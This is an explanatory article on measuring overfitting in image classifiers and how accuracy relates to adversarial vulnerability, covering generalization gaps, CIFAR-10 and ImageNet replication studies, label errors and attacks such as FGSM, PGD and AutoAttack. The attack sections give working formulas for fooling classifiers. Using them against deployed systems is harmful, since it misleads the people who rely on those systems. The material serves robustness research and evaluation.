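# Training and test accuracy in image classifiers: what the gap says about overfitting, and what accuracy says about adversarial vulnerability

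## Training accuracy, test accuracy and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure tunes the parameters on labelled images. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, both on the training images and on images not used in training. If accuracy is much higher on the training images, they say the network overfits.

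Accuracy on ordinary images does not measure another weakness of image classifiers. A network can misclassify an image it had classified correctly after someone changes the pixels in a way that is chosen to mislead the network but is too slight for a person to notice. Overfitting may also explain this weakness, since a network that has memorized its training images might fail on images that differ slightly from them. Testing that explanation requires distinguishing several kinds of accuracy. It also requires care with terms, because "overfitting" has two meanings and measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used.

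### Training, validation and test images

Researchers divide their labelled images into a training set, a validation set and a test set. For each training image, the training procedure computes a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower it. One pass over the whole training set is an epoch. Researchers use the validation set to make choices that the training procedure does not make itself, such as how many epochs to run, and should use the test set only at the end. For example, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, set aside 5,000 of 50,000 training images to decide when to stop training. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, set aside the same number, then trained their final networks on all 50,000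 and measured the test error once per network.

On a set of $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A hesitant right answer counts as much as a confident one. Many papers report the error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy.

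The generalization gap is the difference between two such averages:

$$G = A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}}.$$

Suppose a trained network labels 49,500 of 50,000 training images and 9,300 of 10,000 test images correctly. Its training accuracy is 99.0%, its test accuracy is 93.0%, and the gap is 6.0 percentage points.

The difference between training and test accuracy is an estimate of the true gap. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines the true gap as $|R(f)-\hat{R}_n(f)|$, where $\hat{R}_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples and $R$ is the expected loss over the population they come from. Nobody can compute $R$ for photographs, so researchers estimate it from the test set.

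### Two meanings of "overfitting"

Overfitting sometimes means a large gap between training and test accuracy. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats a training error far below the validation error as a sign of severe overfitting, but adds that this is "not always a bad thing", because the best deep networks often do far better on their training data than on held-out data. It also points out that when the training error is zero, the gap equals the error on new data. A network with 100% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy therefore has a gap of 5 points, which adds no information beyond the test accuracy.

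*Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) measures the gap in losses, $L_{\text{gap}} = L_{\text{val}} - L_{\text{train}}$, and observes that the literature has no threshold above which a model counts as overfitting. Overfitting is a matter of degree, though teachers and papers tend to present it as a yes-or-no condition.

In the other usage, a network overfits when more training, or more parameters, improves its fit to the training set but lowers its performance on the test set. This is harmful overfitting. The usual classroom picture of it is a training loss that keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) use the word this way in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They say that test loss generally keeps falling along with training loss in ordinary deep learning, but they found that it does not in adversarial training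 (training on images perturbed to fool the current network).

Invented numbers for two networks show how the meanings come apart:

| Epoch | Network A: training / test | Gap | Network B: training / test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% / 87% | 3 | 82% / 80% | 2 |
| 100 | 97% / 91% | 6 | 86% / 83% | 3 |
| 200 | 100% / 93% | 7 | 88% / 81% | 7 |

Both networks finish with a gap of 7 points. Network A had no harmful overfitting. Its test accuracy rose throughout training, and stopping at epoch 50 to keep the gap at 3 points would have lost 6 points of test accuracy. Network B's test accuracy peaked at epoch 100 and then fell 2 points while its training accuracy kept rising. Distinguishing the two cases requires the earlier rows as well as the final one, or a comparison with a smaller network.

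### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and three kinds of network

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 10 classes, and each image is only 32 by 32 pixels. The version of ImageNet used for classification has 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. He et al. had to get their result on the ImageNet test images from a test server. Papers commonly report accuracy on the validation images instead, as Huang et al. did, so "validation accuracy" on ImageNet usually serves as test accuracy.

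These networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across its input and produces a stack of new images, called channels or feature maps, that record where each filter responded. The next layer does the same to that stack.

In a ResNet, each small block of layers computes a correction $\mathcal{F}(x)$ to its input $x$, and a shortcut connection adds $x$ back, so the block outputs $\mathcal{F}(x)+x$. If no correction is useful, training can push $\mathcal{F}(x)$ towards zero. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design because deeper plain networks had higher *training* error than shallower ones, which is a failure of optimization rather than generalization. Their CIFAR-10 versions include a 20-layer network with 0.27 million parameters, a 110-layer network with 1.7 million and a 1,202-layer network with 19.4 million.

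In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, concatenated rather than summed as in a ResNet, and adds a few channels, sometimes as few as 12. The network can be small because layers do not have to recompute features that earlier layers already computed. Huang and colleagues' CIFAR versions have between 0.8 and 27.2 million parameters. On ImageNet, their 201-layer network with 20 million parameters had a validation error similar to that of a 101-layer ResNet with more than 40 million.

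Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) designed MobileNets for phones and other small devices. These networks split each convolution into two steps. A depthwise step applies one filter to each channel, and a pointwise step then mixes the channels with 1-by-1 filters. With 3-by-3 filters, this takes 8 to 9 times less computation than full convolutions. The standard model has 4.2 million parameters and reached 70.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.7% for the same layout with full convolutions and 29.3 million parameters.

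### Small changes with a budget

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an image $x$, kept within a stated size, that makes the network answer wrongly. In the definition of Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the attack succeeds if the network's top label for $x+\delta$ differs from the correct label $y$ and $\delta$ belongs to a permitted set $\Delta$. Most research takes that set to be

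$$\Delta_p = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $p$ fixes how to measure size. The permitted set is the core of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker may do. Croce and colleagues also assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network completely.

An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every pixel value change by up to $\varepsilon$. The usual budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which is 8 steps on the 256-level brightness scale of each colour. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and is usually 0.5 for CIFAR-10 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The two budgets allow different changes, so a claim of robustness means little without the norm and the budget. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an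 $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. But the $\ell_2$ budget would allow a single value to change by half the brightness range, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids.

Researchers choose these budgets so that no permitted change alters the correct label. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to such changes is a minimum requirement. An attacker might also rotate an image or shift its colours, and a network that withstands every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 8/255 may still misclassify the result.

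Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the network is right for every permitted change:

$$A_{\text{rob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i].$$

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted change. Making no change is permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on the same images without modification.

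### FGSM, PGD and the trouble with weak attacks

Nobody can try every permitted change, and computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers search for a harmful change instead. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, does so in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ the parameters. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters, but FGSM holds them fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign of this gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value raises the loss, and the attack moves every value by the full budget in that direction. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within the $\ell_\infty$ budget could raise it more.

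The loss usually bends, so projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The search often starts from a random point inside the permitted set.

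*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. It reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD, which correctly labelled 87.3% of clean test images. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Accuracy fell because the stronger attacks were better at finding adversarial examples. When an attack misses an adversarial example that exists within the budget, the image is still counted as robust. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

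The bound is sometimes uninformative, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one cause to the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct label. When $p_y$ is almost exactly 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. In one published defence, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient had been rounded to zero, and that dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

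### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two of them are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget and check progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step and return to the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, which in its basic form is

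$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where the $z$ are the raw class scores (logits) and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third largest of them. The numerator is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. Rescaling the scores changes numerator and denominator alike and cancels out, so inflated scores no longer hide the way. AutoAttack runs a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

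The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses the classifier's scores, but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from published defences. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. A defence by Pang and colleagues had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone, 31.4% in its inventors' own tests, and 0.00% under the full suite.

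RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to every entry under the same budgets. It excludes designs that mainly obstruct gradient attacks, such as networks with random outputs, and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. An adaptive attack lowered the robust accuracy of MeanSparse, the second-placed CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026, from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10%. The leader had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The last-placed network, which had only ordinary training, had higher clean accuracy than the leader, at 94.78%, but 0.0% robust accuracy.

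*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averages results across the 186 adversarially trained models in the benchmark. CIFAR-100 in the table is a related dataset to CIFAR-10, with the same number of images divided into 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
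| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

### Four accuracies

Attacks work on both training and test images, so every network has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy on each set. The generalization gap is clean accuracy on training images minus clean accuracy on test images. The robust generalization gap is the same difference in robust accuracy, measured under the same attack and budget. Neither gap measures vulnerability. If an attack succeeds on every training and test image, the robust gap is zero even though the network has no robustness. According to Bunzel, papers on defences normally report clean and robust accuracy only on test images. To learn whether such a network overfits in clean or robust accuracy, someone has to run it on its training images with and without the attack.

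## How to measure the gap, and what distorts it

Most training programs print a training accuracy after every epoch. This number usually understates how well the finished network fits its training images, sometimes by enough that it falls below test accuracy. Test accuracy has its own sources of error: chance, copies of training images in the test set, wrong labels, and years of researchers choosing networks by their scores on the same test images.

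### Why the logged training accuracy is too low

The training program computes the logged accuracy from the network's predictions during training. Several ordinary parts of training make those predictions less accurate than the finished network's.

Augmentation often distorts the gap most. Before each training step, the program randomly alters the training images, for example by flipping, shifting or cropping them or changing their colours. A common ImageNet recipe cuts out a random rectangle that may cover as little as 8% of the photograph, so some crops miss the object altogether. At test time the network gets the central part of the photograph, which is easier to classify. Some recipes also blend two images, such as a cat and a dog, or paste a patch of one onto the other, and label the result, say, 55% cat and 45% dog. If training accuracy is calculated using the larger share as the right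 answer, "dog" counts as an error, although the picture contains almost as much dog as cat.

Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Training predictions therefore come from only part of the network, while test predictions use all of it. Batch normalization rescales the network's internal values. In training mode it uses the mean and spread of the current batch of perhaps 128 images, so the scores for one image depend on the others in the batch, while in evaluation mode it uses running averages from many batches. The batch noise tends to lower training accuracy slightly, but if the running averages are out of date, accuracy can instead be lower in evaluation mode.

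Finally, the logged training accuracy is an average over the whole epoch, and the network changes during that time. If training accuracy climbs steadily from 60% to 70% during an epoch, the logged value is 65%, but test accuracy is measured at the end, when training accuracy has reached 70%. This matters most early in training and hardly at all once accuracy has levelled off.

Suppose a network has 91% training accuracy in its log and 93% test accuracy, for an apparent gap of −2 points. The same network might get 99% on plain training images, which would make the gap 6 points.

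The remedy is to score the finished network again on the training images, in evaluation mode, with augmentation and mixing turned off and the same resizing and cropping used for the test images. Training and test accuracy must come from the same parameters, whether those are from the best epoch or an average over several epochs. A random sample of 10,000 training images is enough for most purposes, since at 99% accuracy it estimates training accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

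Published papers often omit training accuracy. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, found it missing from many of the papers behind twelve well-known ImageNet networks, and measured it by running the trained networks on all 1,281,167 training images.

### How far chance can move test accuracy

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If a network's accuracy is $A$ on $n$ independently drawn images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

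$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

If a classifier scores 93% on 10,000 test images, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{0.93 \times 0.07 / 10{,}000} = 0.00255$, and the 95% confidence interval is ±0.5 points, or 92.5% to 93.5%. With the same accuracy on 200 images, the standard error is 0.018 and the interval is ±3.5 points, so if the measured gap is 6 points, the true gap could easily be 3 or 9.

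Even work with large datasets can rely on small samples. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, so an accuracy of 77% on a single class is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Strong attacks are slow, and running one on only 1,000 images leaves a robust accuracy of 50% uncertain by about 3 points either way. The robust generalization gap is even more uncertain because it is the difference between two such figures.

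The formula accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Retraining the same network design from a different random start also changes the result. No confidence interval corrects for test images that the network has in effect already seen.

### Copies of training images in the test set

Leakage occurs when information about the test images reaches the network before the test. In the simplest case, a test image also appears in the training set. More often, the training set contains a near-duplicate, such as the same photograph with a different crop or colour balance, or another shot from the same series. A network can classify these test images correctly by memorizing the matching training images, which raises test accuracy and shrinks the gap.

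*Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019), a search for duplicates in the CIFAR datasets, found that 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. A 110-layer ResNet had an error rate of 0% on the CIFAR-10 duplicates and 5.3% on the full test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the duplicates and 26.1% on the full test set. These figures imply that removing the duplicates would raise the error rate by less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, which has few duplicates, and by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, to 28.4%.

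Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, counted far more near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, about 800, or 8% of the test set. They included images that differed in zoom, colour, stretch or a small shift. Even so, the effect is small. If a network has 93% accuracy overall and gets every near-duplicate right, its accuracy $a$ on the other images satisfies

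$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 1.00,$$

which gives 92.4%, a loss of 0.6 points.

### When the loss gap grows and the accuracy gap does not

Many people diagnose overfitting from loss curves, but loss can change when accuracy does not. Cross-entropy loss depends on the probability that the network gives the correct label. If a network misclassifies a test image and gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the loss on that image is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$. If further training lowers the probability to 0.001, the loss triples to 6.9, but accuracy stays the same because the network still misclassifies the image.

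Here is an invented example for a whole test set. The network classifies every training image correctly at both epochs.

| | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Mean loss on the 93% of test images it gets right | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Mean loss on the 7% it gets wrong | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Test loss | 0.233 | 0.378 |
| Loss gap | 0.183 | 0.377 |
| Accuracy gap | 7 points | 7 points |

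The loss gap doubled because the network became more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. This overfitting is harmful if someone relies on the network's probabilities, but not if they use only the top label.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set for well over a decade, and have often kept the networks that scored best on them. A network chosen this way may do better on those images than on images in general. If so, the test set overstates its accuracy, and the measured gap between training and test accuracy is too small.

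Recht and colleagues checked this by building new test sets the same way as the old ones. CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. The researchers found the keyword for every CIFAR-10 image and drew unused pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions. One selected candidates under the original labelling instructions, and another checked them. After removing near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images, they had 2,000 images.

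"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" built a new test set from 208,145 candidate images on Flickr, mostly from the period just after the original collection ended. At least ten crowd workers saw each candidate in a grid of 48 images and marked the ones that showed the target class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who marked it. The grids also contained original validation images, so new images could be chosen with a similar spread of selection frequencies. The new test set has ten images per class, 10,000 in all.

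Let $S$ be the old test set and $S'$ the new one, and let $D$ and $D'$ be the populations behind them. The drop in accuracy splits into three parts:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

The adaptivity gap is how much tuning on the old test set has inflated accuracy on it. The distribution gap is the difference in difficulty between the populations the old and new test sets were drawn from. The last part, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, is the random sampling error of the new test set, at most about 1 percentage point for 10,000 images. It does not involve training accuracy.

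Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the results, with drops that the authors computed before rounding:

| Network | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| ResNet, 32 layers | 92.5% | 84.9% | 7.7 |
| ResNet, 56 layers | 93.3% | 85.0% | 8.3 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
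| DenseNet, 100 layers | 95.5% | 87.6% | 8.0 |
| Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 |
| Best on the old test set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Drops this large are much larger than chance would produce. They could come from adaptivity, a difference in distribution, or both, and one network's result isn't enough to tell which.

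### Why the ranking counts against test-set overfitting

Results from many networks together are better evidence of whether tuning on the test images inflated the scores. Later networks came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, theirs should be inflated the most. They would then lose more accuracy on new images than older networks, and the ranking would change.

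It barely did. Straight lines fit the results closely:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad A_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,A_{\text{old}} - 72.7$$
$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad A_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,A_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

with accuracies in per cent. Both slopes are above 1, so an improvement on the old images went with a larger one on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 network beat the 110-layer ResNet by 4.9 points on the old test set and by 10.3 on the new one.

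A slope above 1 might suggest that the newer networks cope unusually well with new images, but harder images alone would produce it. Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each network has a skill $s$. The network classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy is then

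$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ falls by the same amount for every network. For the 110-layer ResNet, it fell from 1.51 to 1.05. The same shift would lower an accuracy of 97.1% to 92.3%, and one of 88.5% to 76.8%. Two tested networks with 97.1% accuracy on the old images scored 93.0% and 91.9% on the new ones, and one with 88.5% scored 77.5%. So a single change in difficulty, without any test-set overfitting, would produce drops close to those observed at both ends of the accuracy range.

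As the authors acknowledge, the ranking argument doesn't rule out that tuning inflated every network's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order unchanged. Another of their experiments provides evidence on this for CIFAR-10. They split the training set into five parts, then held out each part in turn as a test set and trained on the other four plus the original test images. A VGG network, an older convolutional design, had 93.6% accuracy on the original test set and between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five held-out parts. Two stronger networks did slightly better on every held-out part than on the original test set. If years of tuning had inflated scores on the original test images, those scores should have been higher than the scores on the held-out parts. The comparison is imperfect because researchers often take their validation images from the training set, but it makes a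 large constant inflation unlikely.

### What made the new images harder

On CIFAR-10, the cause of the drop in accuracy on new test images remains unclear. Recht and colleagues retuned a VGG network's settings, but this raised its accuracy on the new images by only half a point. Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for the classifiers in each set and averaged 0.8 points better on the new ones, which suggests that those images were no harder for people.

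For ImageNet there is a better explanation. The authors built two further test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using images that more workers had marked:

| How they chose the images | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread as the old validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-marked images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

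Accuracy thus varied by 14 points depending on how clearly the images showed their class. The first test set was meant to match the old one in this respect, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it did not.

Their explanation is a form of regression to the mean. With only ten or so workers per image, selection frequency is a noisy measurement. The Flickr candidates were mostly worse pictures than the ImageNet images, which had already passed a selection. A candidate with a measured frequency of 0.75 was therefore more likely to be a poor image that got lucky, while an ImageNet image with the same measurement was more likely to be a good one that got unlucky. In a simple model, Engstrom and colleagues assume that true frequencies follow a Beta($\alpha,\beta$) distribution for Flickr and Beta($\alpha+1,\beta$) for ImageNet.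 Matching on the answers of $n$ workers then produces a mixture in which the ImageNet distribution has weight

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, that is 71%. The other 29% follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution.

They then had 40 workers look at each image. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the original measurements had given the new images a slightly higher frequency. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Tuning on the validation set could explain at most part of that remainder.

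### Direct tests for test-set overfitting

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation by deliberately causing it. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, drew new training, validation and test sets, and trained a network with each of 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They then compared choosing the network that scored best on the validation set with choosing the one that scored best on the test set. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight network designs.

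| Network | Test accuracy, chosen on validation set | Test accuracy, chosen on test set | Inflation | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.43% | 94.51% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet, 56 layers | 93.74% | 93.81% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| ResNet, 20 layers | 92.34% | 92.52% | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The inflation was at most 0.18 points for any of the eight designs, less than the ordinary variation between runs. The two kinds of winner did equally well, within noise, on the new CIFAR-10 images from 2019, so the inflation was not real progress. The ranking did not change, but that is weak evidence on CIFAR-10, because the designs were too far apart in accuracy for such small shifts to reorder them. The experiment also covers only one round of random search, not years of research in which each group starts from the last group's winner.

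The opposite approach is to look for signs that a finished network depends on the test set. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) describes a test that needs no new images. Its attack shifts each correctly classified test image by up to five pixels in each direction, looking for a version that the network misclassifies. The test then weights each resulting error by $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of neighbouring images that the attack would move to the same misclassified image.

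Four slightly shifted versions of a photograph, all equally likely to end up in a test set, illustrate the weighting. The network misclassifies one version, and the attack changes the other three into it. The ordinary error count is 1 if the test set contains the misclassified version and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1/4. The weighted count is 1/4 whichever version the test set contains. Over a fair test set, the two error rates should therefore agree, apart from chance. If the network has adapted to the test images, it will classify those exact versions correctly more often than their neighbours, so the ordinary error rate will be lower than the weighted one.

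On the ImageNet training images, the two rates differed, and the test correctly rejected independence with 99.9994% confidence. On the test images, it found no evidence of dependence, with a p-value of 0.96 for a VGG network and 1 for 120 separately trained 50-layer ResNets combined. But this null result is weak evidence of independence by itself, because the test also missed the known dependence on the training set when Werpachowski and colleagues gave it a training sample about as small as the test set.

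It is still unclear why heavy reuse of test sets has done so little harm. Recht and colleagues suggested that researchers may react mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, which reveals little about individual test images, or that the networks people train may be too similar for selection among them to exploit the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which surveys the explanations, adds that a large number of classes makes a test set harder to exploit. Results from machine-learning competitions on Kaggle also suggest that reuse does little harm. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), rankings on the public part of the data predicted rankings on the private part remarkably well, even with thousands of teams.

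*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that reacting only to clear improvements no longer gives much protection against overfitting when a benchmark has several criteria that people can weight as they like. It also reports simple attacks that overfit four language-model benchmarks. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have mostly had a single headline score, and nobody has shown comparable overfitting on either.

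### Wrong labels

Accuracy also depends on the labels being right. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

Wrong labels can widen the gap between training and test accuracy. Suppose 5% of the labels in both sets are wrong at random. A network that memorizes the training labels, errors included, has 100% training accuracy. If it also classifies every test image correctly, it scores only 95% against the faulty test labels, which leaves a gap of 5 points.

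ImageNet's label errors are not random, however, and networks partly learn them. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a large network trained on ImageNet labels. On images with a valid class, it scored 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new ones. The annotators had rejected the original label on 4,150 of these images. EVA-02 gave a correct label on about 1,400 of them. Judging by the paper's other figures, it gave the rejected label on at least another 1,370, which count as correct under the original labels.

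Label errors are more common among difficult images. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that classifiers tend to get wrong, about half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) matched 5,464 of the benchmark's images to originals with usable new annotations and found that 32% had no correct label. A network's remaining errors on ImageNet are therefore not a reliable measure of what it cannot recognize.

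The 2019 replacement test set also has wrong labels, even though its creators reviewed the images by hand. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images are mislabelled. Among images where two dissimilar models gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 4.74% of the time on the original validation set, judged by the new annotations, and disagreed with the dataset's own label 11.15% of the time on the 2019 set. They attribute the excess to wrong labels, which probably account for some of the drop in accuracy between the two sets. This effect may overlap with the bias that Engstrom and colleagues corrected, because workers are less likely to select an image under a wrong label, so the two effects should not be added together.

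### Twelve ImageNet networks

Rohlfs measures overfitting on ImageNet as training accuracy minus accuracy on the 2019 test images, and finds differences of 19.6 to 32.6 points. Each difference combines the generalization gap, which is the drop from training to validation accuracy, with the further drop from the validation images to the 2019 images. The last two columns show these two drops separately, calculated from the accuracies Rohlfs printed. Their sums differ from Rohlfs's totals by up to 0.6 points.

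| Network | Training | Validation | New test | Training − validation | Validation − new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v3 large | 92.9% | 74.1% | 60.5% | 18.8 | 13.6 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 96.3% | 78.8% | 66.5% | 17.5 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 73.2% | 56.6% | 43.5% | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.5% | 79.3% | 67.5% | 16.2 | 11.8 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 90.6% | 77.7% | 65.7% | 12.9 | 12.0 |
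| DenseNet-201 | 89.5% | 76.9% | 64.7% | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.0% | 77.4% | 65.6% | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| MobileNet v3 small | 79.7% | 67.7% | 54.7% | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Inception v3 | 80.9% | 69.5% | 57.6% | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| VGG-19 | 84.7% | 74.2% | 61.9% | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 61.8% | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 77.1% | 69.8% | 57.9% | 7.3 | 11.9 |

On average, the generalization gap is 13.2 points and changing the test set lowers accuracy by another 12.3, so the change accounts for nearly half of what Rohlfs calls overfitting. For the small MobileNet, it accounts for more than half (13 of 25 points).

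Rohlfs suggests that the second half reflects choices of architecture and settings that suited the validation images. That is unlikely, because that half ranges only from 11.8 to 13.6 points, while the generalization gap ranges from 7.3 to 18.8. AlexNet, the oldest design, also loses more than most of the later ones, which had more opportunity to benefit from tuning. A harder set of images, as Engstrom and colleagues describe, fits these numbers better.

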